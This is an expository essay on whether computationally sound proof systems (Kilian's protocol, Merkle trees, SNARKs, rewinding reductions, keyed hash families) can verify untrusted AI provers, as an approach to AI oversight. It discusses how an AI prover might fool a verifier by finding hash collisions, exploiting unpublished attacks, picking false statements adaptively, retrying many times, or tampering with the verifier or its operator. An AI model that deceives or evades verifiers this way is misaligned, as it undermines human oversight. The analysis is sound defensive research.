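# Whether worst-case cryptographic adversary models already cover AI provers

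## What a computationally sound proof promises

In cryptography, a proof system is a procedure by which a prover convinces a weaker party, the verifier, that a statement is true, even though the verifier has no reason to trust the prover. Many of the proof systems in use today are computationally sound. Roughly, this means that false statements may have convincing "proofs", but nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find one. Cryptographers worked out this guarantee in the 1980s and 1990s. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) now applies it to AI models whose work is too long for people to check, with the model as the prover and a human as the verifier. A trained model is an algorithm running on finite hardware, so a guarantee against every efficient algorithm seems to cover it, though how far it does depends on the exact terms of the guarantee.

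### A weak client and an untrusted server

The standard setting is outsourced computing rather than AI safety. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) uses the example of a graduate student who rents a hundred cloud machines for twelve hours to analyse genome data, which cost less than $200 at the time. The answer she gets back may be wrong because the machines had corrupted storage, a bad configuration or a dishonest operator, and she cannot tell by looking at it. Rerunning the job on her laptop would defeat the purpose of renting the machines. Running it on several clouds helps only if they fail independently, and they often share hardware and software. Checking a small sample of the output catches errors only when errors are common.

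Suppose instead that the server returns its answer *y* with a short proof of the statement "program *p*, run on input *x*, outputs *y*", and that checking the proof takes far less computation than running *p*. The student then doesn't need to predict what might go wrong. As Walfish and Blumberg point out, she specifies correct behaviour and anything else fails the check, whether the cause is a broken disk or a cunning adversary. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy described the ambition in 1991 as one reliable PC monitoring a herd of supercomputers. *Delegating computation*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, studies a version in which the client's checking time grows almost in proportion to the size of its input, and the honest server must also finish in a reasonable time.

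### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that the verifier should accept if the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol. Soundness concerns provers that do anything else. If P\* is such a prover, whatever its strategy, and *x* is a false statement, the soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts *x* after interacting with P\*. The error arises because the verifier asks random questions, and a cheating prover may get lucky with the questions. Mathematical proofs do not normally carry a chance of being wrong, but Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff openly accepted one in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), and suggested an error of about 2^−n for a statement *n* bits long.

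A system has statistical soundness if the error is small for every P\*. P\* can be any function that maps the messages so far to a next message, including functions that no computer could evaluate in a feasible amount of time.

Computational soundness shortens the list of provers to the efficient ones, and it takes three terms to say exactly what that means. The *security parameter*, λ, is a number that the designers choose, such as the output length of a hash function in bits. Raising it costs the honest parties a little and ought to cost a cheat a great deal. An algorithm is *efficient*, or polynomial-time, if its running time stays below some fixed power of λ as λ grows; it may toss coins along the way. A function of λ is *negligible* if it eventually drops below 1/λ^c for every constant *c*. So 2^−λ is negligible, and at λ = 128 it comes to about 3 × 10^−39. The function 1/λ^10 also looks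 small, but it is not negligible. The definition then runs:

> For every efficient prover P\* there is a negligible function δ such that, for every false statement *x*, the verifier accepts *x* from P\* with probability at most δ(λ).

Chen and colleagues' formal version gives the cheating prover P\* slightly more freedom by letting it choose which false statement to try to prove after it sees the system's public parameters.

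The definition fixes the prover before δ, so a better prover may have a larger δ. It requires only that each prover's success rate shrink toward zero as λ grows, so it gives no numerical bound for the single value of λ in a deployed system. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) gives a version with such a bound. With security parameter *k*, a prover that consults the hash function up to 2^(ak) times fools the verifier with probability at most 2^(−bk), where *a* and *b* are constants of the system. This bound relies on an idealisation that treats the hash function as a perfectly random black box.

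In a computationally sound proof system, a false statement may well have a string that passes every check. Micali calls such systems deliberately inconsistent and concludes that the mere existence of an acceptable string proves nothing. The verifier's confidence rests on the belief that the process that produced the string had limited computing power. Micali imagines a walker who finds such a proof written in the sand. The walker can treat wind and waves as the computer and the age of the universe as its running time, and may still believe the statement if *k* is large enough. Micali also thinks the restriction to bounded provers matters little in practice, since no physical process will carry out 2^1000 steps while the human race exists. This argument rules out brute force, but not a prover that knows a shortcut through the mathematics of a real hash function. Cryptographers can only conjecture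 that no efficient shortcut exists.

### Why cryptographers settled for less

The weaker notion grew out of work on secrecy. *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge* (Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, 1988) describes a main protocol in which Peggy wants to convince Vic that she knows how to satisfy a logical formula, without telling him how. She draws the formula as a circuit, scrambles the truth table of each gate, and commits to the result. The paper compares a commitment to a bit written on the floor under opaque tape, which Vic cannot read and Peggy can no longer change. Vic then picks one of two challenges at random. Either Peggy strips off all the tape and Vic checks that she scrambled the genuine tables, or she uncovers one row in each table and Vic checks that the rows fit together into a run of the circuit that ends in "true". If Peggy does not know a solution, she can prepare for either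 challenge but not both, so Vic catches her at least half the time. Her chance of passing *k* rounds is then at most 2^−k, which for forty rounds is below one in a trillion.

A digital protocol needs something in place of the tape. In one of the implementations that Brassard and colleagues describe, Peggy could change a covered bit if she could factor a large integer while the protocol was running. Vic's confidence therefore rests on the difficulty of factoring. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, gave protocols like this a separate name. If the verifier's faith must ultimately rest on an assumption, the protocol is an *argument*, and the word "proof" belongs to protocols that hold against an arbitrarily powerful prover. (Others had been saying "pseudo-proof", to which the two objected very strongly.)

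They defended accepting arguments partly because an argument can hide Peggy's solution perfectly, even from a Vic with unlimited computing power. This is possible for every statement in NP, the class of statements whose truth is easy to check given a suitable certificate, whereas perfectly secret proofs for all of NP probably do not exist. Another of their reasons was that a cheating prover has to break the assumption during the conversation, so they thought an algorithm that needed months on a Cray supercomputer would not really matter.

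The lasting reason to accept computational soundness is that it allows shorter proofs. Kilian (1992), in *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments*, described an argument in which the two parties exchange far less data than the certificate contains. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol*, credit it as the first succinct argument. Complexity theorists have good reasons to think that statistical soundness rules out such savings for NP in general. Micali then extended the approach from NP statements to any computation. In his system, the prover's work is polynomial in the running time *t* of the original program, while the verifier's work grows only as a power of the logarithm of *t*.

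He also noticed that a prover with limited power can convince a fast verifier of more theorems than an all-powerful prover can, which seems paradoxical. He explains that a prover may help the verifier or try to deceive it, and that the verifier can safely trust more of what a prover claims when the prover is strong but not too strong.

### Kilian's protocol

Kilian built his argument from two existing parts. One is the probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), an ordinary proof rewritten in a longer, redundant form that a reader can test by sampling. For the student's cloud job, the ordinary proof is the transcript of the run, including every intermediate value. If the statement is true, a correctly constructed PCP always passes the test. If it is false, a verifier who reads a few random positions rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever string the prover writes. Repeating the test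 *k* times independently reduces the chance of accepting a false statement to at most 2^−k. These bounds hold however powerful the prover is. Walfish and Blumberg report that, with refinements, three randomly chosen bits are enough for one test.

Sending the whole PCP would require the client to receive a string longer than the transcript it wanted to avoid reading. But if the server keeps the PCP and answers questions about it, the client has no protection, because the server can see the questions first and invent answers that fit them, cheating every time. So the server must fix the entire string, without sending it, before it learns which positions the client wants.

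A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes this possible. It uses a hash function H, which turns inputs of any length into a short output, such as 256 bits. Since there are far more inputs than outputs, some pairs of different inputs must share an output. Such a pair is a *collision*, and H is *collision-resistant* if no efficient algorithm finds one with more than negligible probability. (Formally, the verifier or a trusted party draws H at random from a family of functions.) Even if the hash function is ideal, an attacker who evaluates it *t* times finds a collision with probability around *t*²/2^λ, where λ is the output length in bits. For 256 bits, the attack takes about 2^128 evaluations. The claim that a particular function comes near that ideal is a conjecture. Micali listed MD4 among the popular candidates, and researchers have since found collisions in it.

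Take a string cut into eight pieces, v0 to v7. The prover hashes neighbours together, level by level:

- h01 = H(v0, v1), h23 = H(v2, v3), h45 = H(v4, v5), h67 = H(v6, v7)
- h0123 = H(h01, h23), h4567 = H(h45, h67)
- root = H(h0123, h4567)

The prover sends only the root. Later, to open piece v3, it sends v3 and three other values, v2, h01 and h4567. The verifier hashes v2 with v3 to get h23, hashes h01 with h23 to get h0123, hashes that with h4567, and compares the result with the root it already holds. The prover sends one extra value for each level of the tree, so the number of extra values grows very slowly as the string gets longer. A string of about a billion pieces needs thirty, which at 32 bytes each is less than a kilobyte.

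Suppose a cheating prover opens the same leaf both as v3 and as a different value, and both openings lead to the same root. The two calculations start from different inputs and end at the same output, so at some level H gave the same output for two different inputs, which is a collision. Anyone who can change an answer after sending the root can therefore produce a collision in H.

With both parts in hand, the protocol takes three messages and a final check:

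1. The prover writes the PCP, builds a hash tree over it and sends the root.
2. The verifier tosses coins and sends the results, which determine the positions it wants to see.
3. The prover returns the contents of those positions, each with its companions from the tree.
4. The verifier recomputes the path from each position to the root and runs the PCP test on the contents. It accepts if everything passes.

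Kilian analysed the security of this protocol only informally. Chiesa and colleagues later proved a bound on its soundness error. The two main terms are the error of the PCP, which holds against any prover, and the probability that a prover opens one position in two ways. A third term is slack from the analysis, which they can shrink by assuming that the hash function resists longer attacks. The limit on the prover's computing power matters only because of the hash tree. A prover with unlimited power could find collisions and choose its answers after seeing which positions the verifier checks.

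### SNARKs and zkVMs

Micali also removed the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. His prover hashes the root to obtain the coin tosses that the verifier would have sent (a step now called the Fiat–Shamir transformation), so the whole proof becomes one message. Such a system is a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, if an extraction procedure can also recover a certificate for the statement from any prover that convinces the verifier. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, lets programmers use this kind of proof by running an ordinary program on a simulated processor and producing, along with the output, a short proof that the program ran correctly. In 2015 Walfish and Blumberg judged that no existing system was practical enough for its inventors to raise venture capital on it, but by 2026 Chen and colleagues described SNARKs as widely used in practice. Blockchains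 are a prominent application, because one machine can process a batch of transactions and the others can check a short proof instead of repeating the work. However, reducing the proof to a single message gives an attacker more time. The prover that Brassard and Crépeau had in mind needed to break the assumption while the verifier waited, whereas a prover that attacks a SNARK built on a fixed, public hash function can work offline for months before sending its message.

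## The argument that an AI prover is already covered

Cryptographers wrote their definition of soundness for opponents whose methods they could not foresee, so it needs no extra clause for AI. The argument that it already covers an AI prover has four premises:

1. The proof system comes with a theorem: if a certain hardness assumption is true, every efficient prover has at most a negligible chance of making the verifier accept a false statement.
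2. The AI, together with its tools and all the computers it uses, is an efficient algorithm.
3. The AI reaches the verifier only through the messages of the protocol.
4. The hardness assumption is true, and the parameters and code are as the theorem supposes.

It follows that the AI has at most a negligible chance of making the verifier accept a false statement.

The logic is simple, since a claim about every efficient prover is also a claim about this one. It is less obvious how anyone could prove such a claim, which has to hold for provers that nobody has built yet, or whether an AI that rents a data centre still counts as efficient. (If the AI can tamper with the verifier's computer or win over its operator, premise 3 is false and no theorem about messages helps.)

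### What the definition leaves out

Chiesa and colleagues define soundness by an experiment. A trusted party draws the public parameters, which for Kilian's protocol means choosing the hash function H. The prover receives these parameters and an *auxiliary input*, which may contain any information. It then chooses a statement, runs the protocol with the verifier, and wins if the statement is false and the verifier accepts. The soundness error is an upper bound on the winning probability of every algorithm that runs for at most *t* steps, and it depends on *t*, the security parameter λ and the maximum length of the statement.

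The definition restricts only the prover's running time. A more intelligent model may well be a better algorithm, but the definition already covers every algorithm that runs in at most *t* steps, including those nobody has found. Intent makes no difference either, because a model that lies on purpose and one that makes an honest mistake are the same prover if they send the same messages. Whatever training put into the weights counts as part of the algorithm or its auxiliary input. The auxiliary input can't contain advance knowledge of H, though, because the trusted party draws H independently of it. Deployed systems that use one fixed, public hash function don't make this draw.

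Other ways of overseeing AI require much more knowledge about the model. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Chen and colleagues point out that this works only if the two have equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them is truthful. A verifier in a computationally sound proof system needs no evidence about the prover's character.

### Turning a cheating prover into a collision finder

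Cryptographers use a reduction because they can't test every efficient algorithm one by one. A reduction is a procedure that would turn any algorithm that cheats successfully into one that solves a problem they believe to be hard. For Kilian's protocol, that problem is finding a collision in H.

Suppose that a prover claims a false statement and convinces the verifier suspiciously often. Save the prover's complete state at the moment after it sends the root of its hash tree, and draw up an empty table with one cell for each of the ℓ positions in the PCP. Then:

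1. Draw fresh coin tosses, as the verifier would, and run the prover on them from the saved state.
2. If its openings match the root, copy the values it reveals into the table.
3. Go back to the saved state and repeat, *N* times in all.

Going back to a saved state is called *rewinding*. Each run reveals only a few positions, but together the runs reveal most of the positions that the prover is likely to open. When the real verifier then tosses its coins, there are three ways it can come to accept the prover's answers.

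- **The string in the table would pass the PCP test on the same coin tosses.** The table was complete before the verifier tossed its coins, so it holds one fixed string. Since the statement is false, any fixed string passes with probability at most *p*, the soundness error of the PCP.
- **The prover reveals a value that contradicts the table.** It has then opened one position in two ways under the same root, which yields a collision in H.
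- **The prover opens a position that is missing from the table.** If it validly opens a given position with probability δ in each run, the chance that *N* runs miss the position and the next one hits it is δ(1 − δ)^N, which is never more than 1/*N*. Adding this up over all positions gives at most ℓ/*N*.

Chiesa and colleagues set *N* = ℓ/ε, where ε is any small number that the analyst likes, and obtain

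> soundness error against provers with time *t* ≤ *p* + *c*(*T*) + ε, with *T* on the order of (ℓ/ε) · *t*.

Here *c*(*T*) is the highest probability that any algorithm running for time *T* has of opening a position in two ways. If H is collision-resistant, *c*(*T*) is tiny and the prover can do little better than the PCP allows. The same loop can also recover a certificate for a true statement from a prover that convinces the verifier.

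The reduction runs the prover and reads its messages without examining how it works internally. For an AI prover, the saved state would consist of the weights, the text in the model's context and the memory of every program it had running. Nobody has to run the reduction on a real model for the argument to hold, because an AI that cheated successfully, combined with a short loop of ordinary code, would be a collision finder. If no efficient collision finder exists, then no such AI exists either, whatever its architecture and however it produces its answers.

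Kilian's protocol is a simple example, but it is not deployed. *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) explains that the known PCPs are extremely inefficient in practice. Practical systems use a related protocol in which the prover commits to several strings in turn and the verifier samples from each. The security proof for the interactive version of these systems rewinds the prover in much the same way, round by round.

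### Does an AI count as an efficient algorithm?

Chen and colleagues treat AI models as powerful but computationally bounded, and few people would disagree. Whether that satisfies premise 2 depends on the theorem's definition of soundness.

Asymptotic definitions describe only how a prover's success shrinks as λ grows, and a single trained model, with a fixed number of weights and a maximum output length, has no growth rate. It trivially counts as polynomial-time, and the theorem places no limit on its success rate at λ = 128. (Definitions such as the one in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) also cover non-uniform provers, which carry separate stored advice for each input length, but they are still asymptotic.) The experiment that Chiesa and colleagues describe handles this case better because it gives a number for each time limit. Premise 2 then becomes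 the claim that the AI and everything it uses perform at most *t* operations. People can estimate the number of operations from hardware and electricity, without knowing how capable the model is.

A model that rents a data centre has a larger *t*. If it evaluates H 10^21 times a second for ten years, it makes about 2^98 evaluations, and its chance of finding a collision in an ideal hash function with 256-bit outputs is around 2^−60. However, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than this figure suggests. If the PCP has 2^30 positions, the reduction multiplies the prover's running time by more than 2^30, so the collision finder it builds needs more than 2^128 evaluations. Brute force would probably find a collision in that many anyway, so the reduction doesn't contradict the hash function's collision resistance, and the bound on the soundness error is above 1. Hash outputs of 384 bits would reduce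 the two terms that rewinding adds to *p* to roughly 2^−40.

Chiesa and colleagues call this loss the "price of rewinding". An analyst can avoid it by treating H as a perfectly random black box, which lets them read the string from the prover's queries to H in a single run. This brings the extra error back to about 2^−60, but only for provers that also treat H as a black box.

An agent that keeps searching until it succeeds may have an average running time but no fixed one. *Expected-time soundness* covers such provers. For PCPs whose verifier chooses which positions to read using only the statement and its coin tosses, Chiesa and colleagues prove a bound in which the factor ℓ/ε shrinks to about log(*q*/ε), where *q* is the number of positions read. This bound requires a stronger assumption, that H resists attackers whose running time is limited only on average.

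An AI prover might recruit people to help it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of debate, invokes the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. On this view human judgement is a computation too, so an AI with a hired staff is still an efficient algorithm, and rewinding it means rewinding a simulation of the staff as well. The post also warns that a polynomial slowdown can be far too long in practice, which is a problem here because nobody knows how many operations equal an hour of a cryptanalyst's thought. Recruited people therefore make no difference under the asymptotic definition, but they add an uncertain amount to *t* under the concrete one. If an employee knows an unpublished attack on H, however, the assumption itself is false.

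Quantum computers are a harder case because they threaten the proof of soundness as well as the assumption. They appear to solve some problems much faster than any ordinary computer, so the definition has to cover efficient quantum provers, and H has to withstand quantum attacks. The reduction in the soundness proof also has to save the prover's state and return to it. This is impossible in general with a quantum prover, because physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state, and reading the prover's answer disturbs the state irreversibly.

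Chiesa, Ma, Spooner and Zhandry found a way around this problem in *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021). After each run, their procedure repairs the prover's state just enough to bring back its original chance of success, without restoring the old state itself. The proof requires the commitment to be *collapsing*, a stronger condition than collision resistance. Roughly, a quantum prover that holds many possible openings at once must be unable to tell whether someone has measured which one it holds. Such commitments exist if quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations.

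In 2024, Chiesa and colleagues extended the result to the interactive form of the more practical protocols. They also noted that many papers build succinct arguments on assumptions that plausibly hold against quantum computers, but prove security only against classical provers. Those theorems don't cover an AI with a quantum computer, even if the assumptions are true.

An AI that reports on its own work also decides what to claim, and it can decide after studying the hash function H. A weaker definition of soundness fixes the false statement before the public parameters are drawn, so it doesn't cover a prover that searches for a false statement suited to H. *Adaptive soundness*, the form that Chen and colleagues use, reverses the order and so covers this prover too. The bound for Kilian's protocol still holds, because the reduction saves the prover's state only after the prover has settled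 on both its statement and its root, and the PCP test is reliable for every false statement. However, the bound applies to each conversation separately. A prover that submits a million false statements may have up to a million times the chance of getting one accepted, so the designers need an error per conversation far below one in a million.

### Who relies on the argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of this argument in *Provably safe systems*. They write that however intelligent a system becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is ...". People can therefore check an AI's proof without knowing whether the AI shares their goals. Checking also takes little computation. One program that checks proofs in the Metamath language has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They want to build such checks into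 hardware, so that a graphics processor, a drone or a DNA synthesiser would not act without a proof that the action meets a formal specification. Humans would write the specifications with help from AI. They call the rules that govern such devices *provable contracts*.

Much of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs no hardness assumption. In a formal logic with true axioms, a false statement has no valid proof, so the AI's computing power is irrelevant. But provable contracts could also check digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, where computing power often matters because forgeries may exist and merely be hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro expect every artificial general intelligence to break codes as well as the best human hackers do today.

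Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, make a narrower claim and define it exactly. A *self-proving model* answers a question and then convinces a fixed verifier, which people have written by hand, that the answer is right. For every question, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*. This is statistical soundness, so it holds even for provers with unlimited computing power that have read the verifier's code, and premise 2 becomes unnecessary. (Other projects train the verifier as well, and may then have a guarantee only against provers like the ones they trained.)

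Completeness is weaker than in a classical proof system, where some honest prover convinces the verifier of every correct answer. We can't expect training to produce exactly that prover, so Amit and colleagues measure how often the model proves its answer on questions drawn from a particular distribution. If it succeeds with probability β, its answers are correct with probability at least β − *s* on that distribution.

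They tested the idea on greatest common divisors, using a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, the model can supply the coefficients −1 and 1, since −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. No coefficients will pass for a wrong answer, so *s* is zero. After training on examples of successful proofs, the model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning, with the verifier's acceptance as the reward, raised the proof rate to 78.3%. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples worked better, raising it to 96.0%.

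In the first of these models, at least 38% of the test questions got a correct answer without an acceptable proof. A user who requires a proof loses some correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. This guarantee matters particularly for reinforcement learning, which tends to find and exploit errors in whatever gives out the reward, because a sound verifier accepts no wrong answers. The main limitation is that each skill needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own trained model.

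*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also distinguishes guarantees that hold against every prover strategy from weaker ones that hold on average over tasks, and places the soundness of self-proving models in the first group. It adds that classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. That assumption is safe when the verifier is a short program, but not when it is a tired human reader.

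Some theorists hope to extend guarantees of this kind to work that only people can judge. The post on debate expresses the hope that debate protocols will play a role in training aligned AI similar to the role of cryptographic protocols in designing secure computer systems, with provable guarantees under clearly stated assumptions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this a research agenda. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, it asks for formal guarantees for methods by which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, and says that all current debate protocols fall short in some way.

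Chen and colleagues want to use only one prover. Classical proof systems need a mathematically defined computation, and asking an expert whether a clause is fair is not one. Chen and colleagues treat such judgements as calls to an *oracle*, a black box that the verifier can consult only a few times. No proof system can work efficiently for every computation that uses an oracle, because the result might depend on every answer. So they prove soundness only for special cases, such as computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, still hopes for results from this line of work, but asks how anyone would formalise the statement that an AI "will be nice", and suggests that formalising it may be most of the problem.

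### Why premise 4 carries the weight

The reduction turns the question of whether an AI can fool the verifier into whether it can find a collision in H within its budget. The hardness assumption rules this out for every efficient algorithm, including undiscovered ones. But nobody has proved the assumption. People believe it because capable cryptanalysts have looked for attacks and failed, which is evidence about the algorithms that humans have thought of. This evidence is weakest for an AI that is better than they are at finding algorithms. So although the definition of soundness doesn't refer to intelligence, the prover's intelligence matters a great deal to how far anyone should trust the assumption. It also matters for the parameters and code, because people produced both and a capable prover can search them for mistakes.

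The argument remains valid despite the objection, and it is still useful to replace the question of whether a particular model will deceive its users with the question of whether H has findable collisions. The first question is hard to study, and its answer may change with the next round of training. The second is a mathematical question that is the same for every model, and cryptographers can work on it without access to any of them. A collision is also easy to check, so anyone who finds one can prove it to others in seconds.

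A cheating prover would have no reason to publish a collision, though. The reduction finds the conflicting openings only by comparing several runs from the same saved state. A real verifier sees one run, with one opening for each position, so if the prover could find collisions, the verifier would accept a false statement and see nothing unusual.

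## Attacks that exist and attacks that someone knows

If collision resistance means that no efficient algorithm finds a collision, then no fixed hash function, such as SHA-256, is collision resistant. Some pair of inputs, X and X′, must collide, and a short program can print X and X′ almost instantly. This efficient program exists, even though nobody can write it because nobody knows such a pair.

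Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, discussed this problem explicitly after earlier papers had mentioned it only in passing. He argues that when people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that there is no efficient algorithm "known to man" that outputs a collision. That is a claim about what people know, and it seems impossible to define mathematically. Cryptography Engineering's *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same point about SHA-512, whose collision resistance means that "no human being knows the algorithm, at least so far as we know".

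Whether an efficient attack exists is a mathematical fact that never changes, but whether anyone knows one can change from one day to the next. Cryptographers could often treat these as the same question, but the difference matters when an AI is good at finding algorithms.

### Two ways to repair the definition

The usual repair replaces the single hash function with a large family. Each member has a label K, called a key although it is public, and the definition measures a collision finder C by its *advantage*:

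> the probability that C, given a randomly drawn key K, outputs two different inputs that have the same output under H_K.

A program with one stored collision now rarely succeeds, because two inputs that collide under one key almost never collide under another. A program that stored a collision for every key would be far too long. "Every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage" is therefore a conjecture that could be true. The theorem on Kilian's protocol uses this definition, which is why it has a trusted party draw H.

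Rogaway thinks keyed families describe practice badly. SHA-1, a widely used hash function when he wrote, starts from a fixed 160-bit constant that one could call the key. But NIST, the US agency that published SHA-1, never claimed to have drawn the constant at random, and a method that found collisions for this constant would probably work for others too. Cryptanalysts were also trying to find a collision in the one function NIST had published, rather than in a random member of a family.

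Rogaway's own remedy keeps the single hash function and changes the theorem. A conventional theorem has the form "if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then an efficient collision finder exists". For a fixed hash function, the second half is always true, so the theorem is trivial. Rogaway instead includes the reduction in the theorem as explicit code. Anyone who knows an attack on the protocol can plug it into this code and so also knows a collision finder. This means nobody can break the protocol as long as nobody can find collisions.

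He illustrates this with digital signatures. Many signature schemes handle only short messages, so the signer hashes a long message and signs the hash. Suppose an attacker obtains signatures on some messages and then forges one on a new message X. If the hash of X is also new, the attacker has forged a signature in the short-message scheme. Otherwise X has the same hash as an earlier message X′, and the two form a collision. The reduction only has to run the attacker, keep a list of messages and compare hashes. It outputs only what this attacker has found, so the mere existence of collisions doesn't matter.

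A stronger form of the theorem requires only that someone possess something that carries out the attack, even if nobody understands how it works. Rogaway's examples include a tamper-resistant device, a big executable program and a brain that does some task well. A trained model also fits, since the company that runs it has the weights but may not know how it works. If the model could cheat in Kilian's protocol, the company could still extract collisions by running the reduction on it.

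### Whose ignorance the verifier relies on

In 2006 it was natural to write about humanity's inability to find a collision, since people designed the attacks. Once machines also search for them, "nobody can find collisions" has to include machines. The verifier needs the prover, and anyone who might help it, not to know an attack. An attack known only to an uninvolved professor does no harm to soundness, but if the prover knows one, the verifier isn't protected by everyone else's ignorance of it.

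However, the verifier can't observe whether the prover knows an attack. It can read the published literature, but adversaries have been ahead of it before. IBM's designers of the DES cipher understood differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general method for attacking ciphers, by 1974, and kept it secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it only around 1990, so for some fifteen years outsiders who judged ciphers by the open literature lacked one of the main tools.

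AI companies may now be in a similar position. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, describe speculation about unpublished results. Firmer evidence comes from Parekh (2026), *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the NSA called for immediate upgrades to encryption after AI companies privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses. Government agencies added that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gives a reason to doubt that the companies are hiding a general break. Proving a theorem that everyone believed, such as the Riemann hypothesis, breaks no encryption, because an attack needs a new idea. This is a fair point about proofs, but AI models have also found algorithms that most experts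 thought impossible.

Soundness has one advantage over secrecy. An attack discovered in 2026 can let someone read an encrypted message they recorded in 2020, but it does not weaken a proof sent in 2020, because the proof's value as evidence depends on what the prover knew at the time. The client therefore mainly needs to be sure of the date the proof was sent.

### An attack that anyone can write down

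Being able to write down an attack is too weak a test of whether it is known, as universal search shows. Leonid Levin described this short, explicit program in 1973. It finds collisions as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor.

The search runs all programs in parallel. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of length L gets a fraction 2^−L of the computing time. These fractions add up to at most 1 because no program is a prefix of another. Whenever a program outputs a pair of strings, the search hashes both and stops if they collide. So if some program of length L finds a collision in *t* steps, the search needs about 2^L · *t* steps, plus the time to check the outputs.

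For a keyed family, a collision finder is one program that works at every security parameter λ, so its length L stays fixed as λ grows, and the slowdown from Levin's search, about 2^L, is a constant. If an efficient collision finder exists, Levin's search is therefore also efficient in the asymptotic sense. Anyone can write down Levin's search today, so under the asymptotic definition there is almost no difference between an attack that exists and an attack that someone knows.

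In practice, the constant makes the search useless. An attack program of 125 bytes has 1,000 bits, so the search takes 2^1000 times as long as the attack. Micali had already dismissed 2^1000 steps as beyond any physical process, and real cryptanalytic code runs to thousands of bytes. The search can't practically find the two-line program for SHA-256 either. Collisions very probably exist among inputs of 130 bits, but finding one by listing programs would take at least 2^256 steps, while brute force needs only about 2^128. Knowing an attack therefore has to mean being able to run it with a realistic amount of computation.

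The factor 2^L arises when a search has no information about which programs to try first. People need far fewer attempts because they have ideas about what to try, and a trained model might too. If a model would write a working attack once in a million attempts, the factor is about a million, whatever the program's length. Nobody can calculate the probability that a given model assigns to an undiscovered attack, and for a good hash function it may be practically zero. But training can change this probability by an enormous factor, and the asymptotic definition ignores constant factors.

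### What nobody has proved

Keyed families let us state collision resistance as a proper conjecture, but nobody has proved it for any family. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient algorithm for solving them.

If P = NP, collisions are easy to find in every hash family. For any key K, whether there is a colliding pair whose first bit is 0 is an NP question, because the pair itself would be a certificate for "yes". An efficient algorithm could therefore answer it, which determines a first bit, and then find the remaining bits one at a time in the same way. Every argument system that relies on collision resistance would then lose its guarantee. P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to guarantee collision resistance, because it means only that some instances are hard, and a hash function needs collisions to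 be hard to find for almost every key.

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds. In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something nearly as good is true, and there is hardly any cryptography. In *Heuristica*, hard instances exist but are too rare to find efficiently. In *Pessiland*, hard instances are common, but nobody can generate one together with its solution, so cryptography still fails. *Minicrypt* has one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. These are enough for secret-key encryption and digital signatures. *Cryptomania* also has public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a secret over a public line. Kilian's protocol doesn't need Cryptomania, but it perhaps needs a little more than Minicrypt, because it uses a collision-resistant hash family and nobody knows how to build one from an arbitrary one-way function. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could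 End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that AI mathematics might break public-key encryption. Arguments based only on hash functions could survive that.

In autumn 2026, AI models settled two old questions close to P versus NP, and the answers point in opposite directions. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant *c* > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October and Anthropic soon released its own refutation. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n / √log n))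 steps, which is fewer than 2^(cn) for every *c* > 0 once *n* is large enough.

Even if the hidden constant were 1, with logarithms to base 2, the new algorithm would overtake the older ones, which take about 2^(0.39n) steps, only for formulas with around 2^550 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the method will never beat the solvers already in use. So the attack exists and people know it, but nobody can use it, and it doesn't endanger any hash function.

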